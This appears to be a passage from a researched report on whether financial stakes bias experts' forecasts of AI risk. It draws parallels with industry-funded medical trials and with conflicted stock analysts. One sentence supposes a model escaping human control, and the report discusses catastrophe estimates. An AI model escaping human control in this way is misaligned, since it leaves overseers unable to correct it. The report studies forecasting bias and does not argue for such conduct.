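This contrast suggests that ordinary industry employment doesn't explain the leaders' forecasts. Their much larger stakes might explain them, but so might their personalities, their access to unreleased models or the need to inspire staff. The leaders were also speaking or writing for an audience, and the report picked out their boldest claims, whereas the panellists answered fixed questions. The gap between the forecasts doesn't show which side was wrong.

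The institute later corrected its description of one figure in this comparison. Its report originally gave 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the real state of AI. Readers pointed out that the 23% was therefore a predicted vote share. Someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and that a majority never would, would still have answered 23%. The institute reworded the claim to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Because the figure is a vote share, multiplying it by the ninth wave's 10% does not give the panel's overall risk estimate.

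In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups for the probability of each scenario: staff from the organisations that build frontier models, academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%, somewhat above official forecasts. The differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

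AI company staff have an obvious interest in believing that their products will transform the economy, but their median growth forecast was the same as everyone else's. This is evidence against a strong tendency to exaggerate, at least in survey answers. It isn't evidence about catastrophe, because the paper concerns growth, employment and inequality, and a person could forecast these accurately while playing down the chance that a model escapes human control. A shared median can also hide a minority in one group with extreme forecasts.

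### Trust in companies

Experts in industry and academia differ most in their views of the companies themselves. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024. Pew found them through author and presenter lists from 21 AI conferences. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

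The two groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so the 21-point gap is unlikely to come from staff trusting institutions more in general. Loyalty or financial interest could explain it, but so could knowledge, since staff see precautions that outsiders don't. Researchers who distrust companies may also stay in universities. Academics have their own interests too, since they compete with companies for talent and influence, and most of the London respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

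Trust in companies matters for a risk estimate because many of the ways AI could go wrong depend on whether developers take precautions. Still, someone can distrust companies because they expect them, for example, to use AI to discriminate or invade privacy, and yet think catastrophe very unlikely. The survey did not ask these experts to turn their distrust into a probability.

The London survey also asked whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission, a question in which companies had an even more direct financial interest. This rule would make training data much more expensive, so we would expect biased industry researchers to oppose it. But 43% of industry researchers supported it, compared with 47% of academics, and the difference was not significant. Many of these industry researchers probably worked for firms that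 would never have to pay for such data. Even so, their support is a reason not to assume that staff simply adopt the position that would make their industry the most money.

### Why a gap, or no gap, can mislead

"Industry" includes many people who own no shares in an AI developer, such as a machine-learning engineer at a bank, as well as early OpenAI employees with millions of dollars in equity. Averaging their estimates together dilutes any effect of the equity. If a stake lowered the estimates of the 20 LEAP panellists at leading companies by 4 percentage points and left the other 56 unaffected, the average for all 76 would fall by only about 1 point.

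Outside experts can have financial stakes too. Professors can consult for companies, own technology shares or hope for a job in industry. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. If company staff and outside experts both have stakes that push their estimates in the same direction, comparing them will understate the bias in each group.

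Selection is a harder problem, because people's beliefs about AI affect where they work. Suppose company staff in a survey estimate the risk at 5% on average, and academics estimate it at 15%. Everyone may have started at 15%, with those who joined companies gradually talking themselves into lower estimates. Or people who already believed 5% may have taken company jobs while the others refused on principle, and nobody changed their mind. Both explanations would produce the same survey result.

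Selection can also hide bias. Suppose that the people who join AI companies, like the founders in Garrison Lovely's account, start out more worried than average and put the risk at 20%. If their financial stakes lower their estimates to 10%, and academics also say 10%, a survey will find no gap even though the stakes halved the employees' estimates. The small differences in the LEAP and Chicago results are compatible with no bias, but also with large selection and bias effects that cancel out.

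Prior beliefs can produce large differences in risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute grouped participants by opinion, so the result doesn't measure the effect of employers. But it shows how much estimates can vary for other reasons, and even a modest imbalance of worried people and sceptics could outweigh the effect of a financial stake.

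In the survey by Grace and colleagues, industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among people who didn't respond. The effect on the overall average can be small. Suppose 30% of the people who didn't respond worked in industry, and the response rate was 15%. Industry researchers would then make up about 18% of respondents and about 28% of everyone contacted. If industry researchers' risk estimates averaged 3% and academics' averaged 9%, the average would be 7.9% among respondents and 7.3% among everyone contacted.

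The greater danger is that the industry researchers who respond differ from those who don't. Staff with non-disclosure agreements may avoid surveys, especially if their opinions would embarrass their employer. Field's response rate was about 10%, and O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed responses from about 4% of them. They warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, their secrecy could make it harder to hear from researchers.

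Comparing industry answers in one survey with academic answers in another is also unreliable, because differences in wording can change estimates by more than employment plausibly would. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events.

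### A study that could separate selection from bias

To find out whether financial stakes change risk estimates, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record how much they own. They could survey staff before or soon after they join a company, every year while they work there, and again after they leave. Each time, they would record the value of the person's shares and options and roughly what proportion of the person's wealth they make up, since $1 million matters more to someone with no other savings. They would also survey similar people who considered a company job but did not take one.

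If financial stakes bias people, their risk estimates should change as their holdings grow, and perhaps move back after they sell. If selection explains the gap between company staff and outside experts, new recruits' estimates should already differ from other researchers' when they join, and then change no more than outsiders' do. To separate views on AI's danger from views on how fast it will progress, a survey should ask for the risk under slow and rapid progress and for the probability of each. It should also define the harm and the period exactly, as LEAP's ninth wave did.

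Holdings also grow with seniority, and senior staff know more about the models, so the effect of money is hard to separate from the effect of knowledge. Researchers could partly solve this by studying changes in wealth that employees did not choose, such as a sudden rise in the share price. Suppose that over a year in which the price jumps, staff with large holdings lower their average risk estimate from 12% to 9%, while colleagues in similar jobs with small holdings lower theirs from 12% to 11%. Both groups saw the same technical progress, so the 1-point drop they share probably has nothing to do with the size of their holdings, but the further 2-point drop among large holders may be an effect of the money. This reasoning fails if the large holders learned something their colleagues did not, so researchers would need to match people by team and access to information as well as by job title.

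Employees would have to trust that their company could not see their answers, and even then they might not write down what they believe. To reliably detect a gap as small as the one Field found between industry and academia, the study would also need about 250 people in each group, many more than existing surveys have recruited from leading developers. Adding a question about shareholdings to LEAP would be a cheap first step, because LEAP already surveys the same people repeatedly and plans to continue until 2028. However, it has only about 20 panellists at the leading companies, so it could detect only a large effect.

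## Company funding and the results of medical studies

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on how money affects research, because thousands of clinical trials address similar questions and most published reports name their funder. Researchers can therefore sort trials by who paid for them and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that hundreds of these comparisons have been published since the mid-1990s. They have repeatedly found a funding effect, in which company-funded studies favour the company's products more often than other studies do.

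### How large the effect is

In an early comparison, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 review articles (papers that summarise earlier research) from 1980 to 1995 on the health effects of passive smoking. Reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. This figure is probably a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than the ratio of percentages. For example, if 10% of the other reviews found no harm, their odds would be 1 to 9, and odds 88 times as high would mean that about 91% of the industry-linked reviews found none.

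The authors were summarising much the same research, so the gap probably came mainly from what they included and how they interpreted it. That makes these reviews a closer parallel to AI risk estimates than a drug trial is. Few followed a systematic method, which left a lot to the authors' discretion, and three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding. Tobacco companies could also have sought out people who already doubted the harm, which may explain part of the gap.

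The main overall estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues combined 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

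The evidence on harms is much weaker. The review by Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on harms, and its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be a third less likely to report favourable results on harms, or almost three times as likely. The campaign group TranspariMED (2017) nonetheless summarised the review as finding that company studies routinely show fewer harms.

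Part of the gap in efficacy may be legitimate, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial unless it already expects success, whereas academics also test old or doubtful treatments. Lundh and colleagues still attributed the effect to bias, and found that the usual quality checks could not explain it. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients, for example, and were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment).

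Cochrane's website still carries the 2017 edition of its review, whose literature search ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both percentages are probably high partly because trials of successful treatments attract more citations.

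Industry funding does not always go with larger reported benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers 49 animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry money found larger benefits. One possible reason is that a company gains little from exaggerating an animal result, because it would then have to pay for human trials that fail, while an academic may need a positive result to publish. The studies with industry money were still more likely to state a favourable conclusion (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although that gap could be due to chance.

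Results favoured sponsors most in studies that relied on modelling. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews estimates of whether statins are worth their price. Every company-sponsored study concluded that the statin it assessed was good value compared with the alternatives, including rival statins. Competing companies cannot all be right about that for the same patients. These models resemble AI forecasts more closely than trials do, because the analyst has to make assumptions about things nobody has yet observed.

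### How the effect arises without false data

A sponsor can influence a study's result without anyone inventing data. The Cochrane reviewers listed several ways, including the framing of the question, the study's design and analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

The VIGOR trial, funded by the drug company Merck, shows how several effects of company funding can combine. The statistician Jonathan Sterne used it as an example in a talk (Sterne (2013), *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*). VIGOR compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen. Sterne thought Merck's interests had probably influenced the choice of naproxen. Older painkillers of its type were known to damage the stomach and gut,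 so a gentler new drug would look good in comparison. The main outcome the trial set out to measure was also damage of this kind, and rofecoxib clearly caused less of it.

In a trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen, the patients on rofecoxib had about five times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The trial compared only these two drugs, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The paper described the results as consistent with naproxen protecting the heart and rofecoxib not doing so, which presented a possible danger as merely the absence of a benefit. For this to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks (1 − 1/5). A 2006 analysis of many trials found that drugs like rofecoxib moderately increased the risk of heart attacks and similar events.

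The journal disclosed that 11 of the 13 principal authors had financial associations with Merck and that the other two were its employees. It also published the heart attack results. Even so, Merck issued a press release in 2001 that reaffirmed the drug's "favourable cardiovascular safety". The company withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

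Unpublished results can also create a funding effect. Suppose six trials of a useless drug find changes in patients' health of +4, +3, +1, −1, −3 and −4 points, which average zero. If the company publishes only the three positive trials, a reviewer who pools them will find an average benefit of 2.7 points. Sterne believed something similar had almost certainly happened with the flu drug Tamiflu.

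### The rules medicine adopted

Medical journals commonly require authors to declare their financial ties. Many use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which asks about funding for the work and about other relevant payments in the past three years. General science journals have similar policies, covering the past three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). Editors usually have no easy way to check these declarations. According to TranspariMED, the Cochrane reviewers also pointed out that journals often fail to enforce the duty to disclose a sponsor's role in designing, conducting and publishing a study.

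In the US, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report most payments and gifts to doctors and teaching hospitals. The law doesn't forbid these payments, but the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments, so anyone can compare a doctor's own declarations with what companies say they paid.

Trial registration addresses unpublished results. In September 2004, several major medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered at the start. The *Lancet* had called for registration in 1999, but the *BMJ*'s editors complained that five years of industry resistance and government inaction had followed. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many drug and device trials and required sponsors to post results. Registration lets reviewers notice when a result is missing,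 but it does not stop a sponsor from choosing a comparison treatment that favors its product.

The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that panels writing treatment guidelines should have a chair with no conflict of interest, and that members with conflicts should be a minority. This standard binds only the organisations that adopt it, whereas US law governs the committees that advise the drug regulator. Cochrane applies a narrower form of recusal to its reviewers. Six reviewers who worked on *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* had also written studies that the review covered, and they took no part in deciding whether to include those studies or in grading them.

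A few journals refuse some company-funded research altogether. Iso, Matsuo and colleagues (2018) announced in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* that their journal would no longer consider research funded by the tobacco industry. They based the decision on their association's duty to prevent illness from tobacco, a reason that would apply even to an unbiased study.

### Should a study lose marks for its funding?

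Bero and Sterne disagreed in 2013 over whether Cochrane should add funding source to its tool for judging a trial's risk of bias, meaning the danger that flaws in the trial's methods have distorted its result. At the time, reviewers used the tool to rate six standard items as low, unclear or high risk. Bero argued that funding source should be another item because it fits the definition of a bias and researchers had measured its effect. In her view, opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias, measure it perfectly and adjust for it.

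Sterne replied that skilled professionals usually run company trials under detailed procedures, and that there was little evidence of worse methods or more fraud. He thought the main problems were selective reporting, missing trials and the choice of comparator, and that a lower grade for each published trial would not fix them. If the negative Tamiflu trials are missing, the bias is in the pooled estimate, and marking down the positive trials does not recover the missing results. He wanted Cochrane reviews to display conflicts of interest routinely. In his view, heavy company involvement should make reviewers search harder for unreported results and examine the comparator closely, but it was not in itself a reason to dismiss the evidence.

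The disagreement depends on how well reviewers can detect the flaws that funding produces. If they can find them all, a separate item for funding would penalise the same flaw twice, but otherwise the funding source provides information that the rest of the checklist misses. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* includes comments from another group of researchers who also made the argument about missed information. Sterne accepted that the item on selective reporting worked badly, because reviewers often answered "unclear" and the ratings were unreliable. Lundh and colleagues' finding that standard checks do not explain the funding effect supports Bero. But Sterne would also have predicted it, since those checks were not designed to catch a poor comparator or an unpublished trial.

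Cochrane has mostly followed Sterne. According to *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, its revised tool has five items, and funding is not one of them. However, Cochrane now calls it "highly desirable" for reviewers to address conflicts of interest, and suggests that they consider marking trials that raise "notable concern" about them. Reviewers can then check whether the overall answer depends on those trials. The e-cigarette reviewers included studies funded by the tobacco or vaping industry, repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions.

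### Industry funding in technology and AI research

Some writers on AI already treat funding in a similar way. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, includes controlled studies of the coding assistant Copilot that its vendor, GitHub, funded. The review describes these studies as rigorous, but it flags the conflict of interest, relies on independent research where possible and tells readers to weight the vendor's findings accordingly.

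The mechanisms behind the funding effect also have close parallels in technology research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025), in a paper on industry influence, describe a Twitter study of whether fact-checking notes from users reduced the spread of misleading posts. The researchers counted only the sharing that happened after a note appeared, and found a meaningful reduction. But most sharing happens before then, so counting all of a post's shares would have made the notes look much less effective. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that researchers usually judge medical AI by its accuracy and not by whether patients do better.

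Registration has worked less well than in medicine. Journals that publish technology research do not usually require it, even for experiments on users' health. The academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta registered their plans in advance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that it later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced it during the study period, and they compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution.

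Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They found that 49% of the papers had at least one author with a tie recent enough to disclose, but only 20% contained any visible sign of one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. A third of the academic editors also had ties, none of which appeared in the published papers.

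These ties include past collaboration as well as money, and they count even if the paper concerns a different company's platform. But when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Technology research has no equivalent of Open Payments to fill this gap.

The same study found some evidence that industry ties affect which topics are studied. These ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work, which is more likely to reveal harm from a company's design choices. The researchers could not tell whether companies had changed scientists' priorities or had funded people who already worked on topics that suited the companies.

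The largest study of company funding in AI research, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), measured citations. It analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded less than 2% of papers in 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, the median paper with company funding received 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none.

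These numbers are weaker evidence of influence than they appear. Company funding often comes with data and computing power, and researchers frequently cite the software tools that companies publish. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas interpret this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%. They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other company-funded work more than average. By their own measure, however, papers with other funding or none had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group.

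Neither study tests whether company-funded papers are more likely to reach conclusions that suit the company, as Lundh and colleagues did in medicine. A similar test for AI would need many studies of one question, such as whether a particular safeguard prevents misuse, and judges who rated the conclusions without knowing who had funded each study. If 60% of independent studies were favourable and the effect of company funding were as large as in medicine, reliably detecting it would take about 125 company-funded studies and 125 independent ones.

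### What outsiders can check

A clinical trial produces data that other people can reanalyse. In the 16 Cities Study, researchers with tobacco industry funding concluded that people were exposed to much less second-hand smoke at work than at home, after combining workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* explains that other researchers found significant exposure at work when they presented the same data differently. Outsiders do not always have access to the data. Only 5 of the 409 trials that Siena and colleagues examined clearly made their data available to others, though 359 had published a full protocol.

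A developer's finding that its model is below a danger threshold resembles a medical trial because outsiders can criticise the test or repeat it if the company gives them access. The medical evidence is therefore most relevant to such findings, and Sterne's advice to look for missing results and convenient comparisons applies almost unchanged.

Amodei's 25% estimate has no protocol or data behind it that anyone could reanalyse. A reader who follows Sterne and looks for specific flaws has almost nothing to examine, which leaves Bero's approach of treating the financial stake itself as a reason for doubt. In medicine, hundreds of comparisons support that approach, usually showing that company funding pushes results in the company's favour. No comparable evidence exists for personal probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

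## Stock analysts whose banks did business with the companies they rated

A stock analyst's rating is one expert's judgement about the future, so it resembles an expert's estimate of AI risk more closely than a drug trial does. Many analysts worked for banks that earned fees from the companies they rated. Researchers could compare the ratings with share prices soon afterwards and measure how much worse the conflicted ratings were and whether investors had allowed for the difference.

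### How the conflict works

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it pays a bank to act as lead underwriter, which sets the price and finds buyers. The bank also employs analysts, who publish ratings such as "buy", "hold" or "sell" for investors. Investors want accurate ratings, while the company wants favourable ones. In the 1990s, US rules barred an underwriter's analysts from giving opinions on the value of the new shares for the first 25 days after the IPO.

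The finance researchers Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, describe how this conflict affected individual analysts. An analyst's pay depended partly on reputation, especially in an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions, and partly on revenue. Analysts who helped win underwriting deals could receive bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who did not. In surveys of executives who took companies public in the 1990s, about 75% said the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing an underwriter. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, set the goal of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

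Analysts at other banks were not fully independent either. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) points out that a bank with no current business from a company may hope to win some later. Comparing an underwriter's analysts with analysts elsewhere therefore probably understates the bias.

### How the underwriters' recommendations performed

Michaely and Womack made this comparison for 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations published within a year of the IPO, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. For each recommendation they calculated an excess return, the share's return minus the return on shares in companies of similar size. A share that rose 10% while shares in similar-sized companies rose 15% had an excess return of −5%.

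In the year after the recommendation, the underwriters' picks had an average excess return of −5.3%, against +13.1% for the other analysts' picks, a gap of 18.4 percentage points. The medians were also far apart, at −11.6% and +3.5%, so a few extreme shares did not create the gap. It was still 15.5 points after the researchers allowed for company size, industry and the time since the IPO.

The underwriters' picks did worse than other analysts' picks, even though a bank examines a company closely before selling its shares. That knowledge therefore did not outweigh the conflict of interest. Weaker analysts alone don't explain the gap, because at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the analysts' picks did better when another bank had taken the company public. If each bank had been equally likely to do better with clients or non-clients, a result at least this lopsided in favour of non-clients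 would occur less than 1% of the time.

The timing of the recommendations suggests that some were meant to prop up a client's share price. In the 30 trading days before an underwriter's "buy", the company's shares typically fell by 1.6% relative to similar companies, but they rose by 4.1% before a "buy" from another firm.

The high ratings may also have more innocent explanations. A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and an analyst who helped to sell the shares may become attached to the company and overlook bad news. Michaely and Womack could not rule these out. An investor deciding how far to trust a rating can ignore the cause, because the rating is too high under any of these explanations. The cause matters more to a regulator, because a rule about analysts' pay will not stop companies from choosing banks that already think highly of them.

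Investors made some allowance for the conflict, but much too little. In the three days around a recommendation, prices rose by 2.7% if it came from the underwriter and 4.4% if it came from someone else. The 1.7-point difference could be due to chance, and even if real, it was less than a tenth of the gap a year later.

### Which investors discounted the ratings

The economists Malmendier and Shanthikumar found in *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007) that large investors discounted analysts' ratings while small investors took them literally. Their 2004 working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, describes the evidence at length and covers recommendations from October 1993 to December 2002.

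Ratings in this period were generous overall, with fewer than 5% of the 121,130 recommendations in the working paper's summary being "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), unaffiliated analysts' ratings averaged 3.76. Ratings from affiliated analysts, whose banks had recently sold securities for the company or soon would, averaged about a quarter of a point higher. Affiliated analysts also left favourable ratings in place about 70 days longer.

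Stock exchange records do not show who made each trade, so the researchers inferred the type of investor from the trade's size. They treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming from institutions such as pension funds, and set aside those in between. They then worked out whether the buyer or the seller had started each trade, meaning which of them had demanded immediate execution. If buyers started 60 of 100 small trades in a share and sellers started 40, the imbalance was (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.2. The researchers compared this with the usual imbalance for that share and group of investors to see whether a recommendation had led to unusual buying or selling.

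When an unaffiliated analyst issued a "strong buy", both small and large investors bought. After a "buy", small investors bought and large investors traded as usual. After a "hold", small investors traded as usual and large investors sold. Large investors in effect read each rating as one step lower than its label. They discounted "buy" and "strong buy" ratings further when the analyst was affiliated, while small investors reacted to those ratings much as they did to ones from unaffiliated analysts.

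A portfolio that took ratings literally, buying on every "buy" or "strong buy" and selling on every "sell" or "strong sell", did 17.8% worse than the market over a year if it followed affiliated analysts and 4.5% worse if it followed unaffiliated ones. Large trades around the recommendations earned 4 to 5 percentage points more per year than small trades.

Trade size is only a rough guide to who is trading, because an institution that splits up a large order looks like several individuals. But this error would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

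A more serious objection is that small investors may have lacked information rather than judgement. Companies publicly announced which bank had underwritten their shares, but an individual would have had to look this up for every rating. That could explain why small investors treated affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike. It does not explain why they failed to discount ratings in general, because anyone who followed ratings could see that analysts hardly ever said "sell".

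Small investors could also have avoided the problem by following the ratings of independent firms. Of the 382 brokerage firms in the sample, 105 never underwrote any shares, and some advertised their independence. Shares that these firms rated "buy" or "strong buy" did about as well as the market over the following year (−0.2%), while shares given the same ratings by affiliated analysts did 18.2% worse than the market. Yet small investors seemed to react less to the independent firms' favourable ratings than to other firms'. The statistical evidence for this is borderline. Small investors may also not have heard of some of the independent firms, although the pattern for "strong buy" ratings persisted among the larger ones.

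Competition between analysts did not correct the bias either. Affiliated analysts' ratings exceeded the average by more when more analysts covered the share. This is only a correlation, since heavily covered companies differ from others in many ways, but it does not support the hope that competition from honest experts will make biased ones less biased.

To correct a biased rating, an investor had to know the direction and rough size of the bias, for example that "hold" was really a reason to sell. Professional investors could learn this because they followed ratings all day and saw the results. An individual who learned only that a bank had underwritten a company's shares would not have known how far to mark down the bank's rating.

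Small investors began to adjust once the conflict became a public scandal. Press coverage rose sharply in August 2001, when an investor who blamed biased recommendations for his losses settled the first lawsuit of this kind. In May 2002, the bank Merrill Lynch reached an initial settlement with the state of New York. From then until the end of 2002, small investors sold after "hold" ratings and bought after "buy" ratings from independent firms. Information about the conflict had been available before the scandal, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest that small investors reacted to vivid examples, such as the Merrill analyst Henry Blodget privately calling shares he had publicly promoted "crap". This evidence is limited because it covers only eight months of trading in a falling market. Laboratory experiments can test more directly how people respond to a warning about a conflict.

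### The 2003 settlement and the rules that outlasted it

In April 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Merrill Lynch and Blodget. According to a summary in NYU's database of securities cases, the complaint against the bank alleged that Merrill's reports on two internet companies had broken antifraud law, and that its reports on five others had conflicted with the analysts' negative private opinions.

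Merrill and eleven other banks became part of the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which was worth $875 million according to Roland's *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (2025). Under its lasting restrictions, the banks had to put barriers between analysts and investment bankers, fund independent research and make standard disclosures, as Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) explains. One of the strictest terms required a chaperone for every communication between the two groups.

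The settlement bound only those twelve banks, but two sets of rules apply much more widely. One is the SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, or Regulation AC, which requires analysts to certify that a report expresses their own views and to state whether anyone paid them for a particular recommendation. This is aimed at analysts who praise shares they privately think are bad investments. An analyst whose sincere opinion is too favourable because of motivated reasoning can still sign the certificate honestly.

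The other is Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC supervises. FINRA adopted the rule in 2015 to replace an earlier one. *Time to Move On*, by FINRA's president, Robert Cook, summarises its requirements. Investment bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Firms may not base that pay on an analyst's contribution to banking business, and analysts may not solicit such business. Reports must prominently disclose conflicts, such as the analyst's own holdings in the company. The rule therefore combines disclosure with partial independence, although analysts still work for the bank. It applies to the remaining settlement banks and more than 250 other firms, including their analysts who rate AI companies' shares.

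The settlement's restrictions ended in December 2025. The original terms had provided for new rules to replace them, and a court had already loosened some in 2010. The banks argued that the rest were no longer necessary, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). On 5 December, the SEC agreed that ending them was in the public interest, citing Rule 2241, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A judge granted Merrill's request eleven days later, and Cook reports that the court has approved the changes. Regulation AC and Rule 2241 remain in force, but FINRA was planning to streamline its research rules as of May 2026, according to freewritings.law's *FINRA Forward a Year of Progress Report Highlights Achievements* (2026).

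Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected to the decision, particularly to the loss of the chaperones. His example was an analyst at a bank outside the settlement who had improperly solicited business from a company planning an IPO in 2014. Cook replied that analysts at several settlement banks had done the same in that offering, and that FINRA had punished both groups under its own rules. Neither the settlement nor FINRA's rules, then, reliably prevented such behaviour, and Cook, who runs FINRA, has an obvious interest in defending its rules.

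### What changed after the scandal and the reforms

Some analysts became more willing to criticise clients before the settlement. Between October 1993 and the end of 2002, analysts in the working paper's sample gave only 154 "sell" or "strong sell" ratings to companies whose shares their banks had underwritten, and 69 of those came in 2002. Morgan Stanley, which was trying to repair its analysts' reputation, issued 22 of the 69. Falling share prices also gave analysts a legitimate reason to be more pessimistic, but the timing suggests that public scrutiny had a separate effect.

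In a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, Dong compared how investors responded to recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Afterwards, investors traded more in response to recommendations, especially small investors, whose trades also became more profitable. Dong attributes the extra trading to greater confidence in analysts whose conflicts had weakened. But small investors had already begun to discount ratings in 2002, so they may have profited more partly because they read ratings more sceptically, rather than because the ratings were more honest.

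The reforms may also have reduced the supply of research. Cook cites a 2022 study by SEC staff that confirmed analysts were covering fewer companies, particularly smaller ones, and he attributes the decline to various factors. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, expects the end of the settlement to expand coverage by lowering compliance costs, according to a statement on Mondo Visione. The settlement's restrictions bound only twelve banks, so it is hard to blame them for a decline across the whole market. Uyeda's prediction can at least be tested, because if he is right, coverage should recover fastest at those banks.

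Spindler makes the bolder claim in *Conflict or Credibility* that conflicted research was good for capital markets. A company selling shares risks lawsuits if its offering documents are too optimistic, so it may keep quiet about good news. A bank can convey some of that news by rating the company favourably. He also argues that promising favourable research committed the bank to seeking a higher price for the shares.

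Michaely and Womack's results support the first part of this argument at six months after the IPO but not at two years. At six months, shares that only the underwriter's analyst had recommended had an average excess return of 18.1%, compared with 4.8% for shares that nobody had recommended. After two years, the figures were −18.1% and −2.3%. If the ratings had mainly conveyed good news about the companies, the early gains should have lasted. The results are not evidence about the second part, which concerns the price a company receives rather than the accuracy of the rating.

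### What made the discount measurable

Professional investors could learn how much to discount ratings because analysts issued thousands of them on a common scale and the outcomes were known within months. Analysts whose banks had no underwriting tie rated similar companies, so investors could compare the two sets of ratings. Everyone also knew that the pressure was toward higher ratings, since companies always want those.

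The size of the bias was hard to estimate precisely. Michaely and Womack found an average gap of 18.4 points, but they had only 214 recommendations and share prices varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 34 points. An investor who relied on their study alone could justify either a small discount or a very large one.

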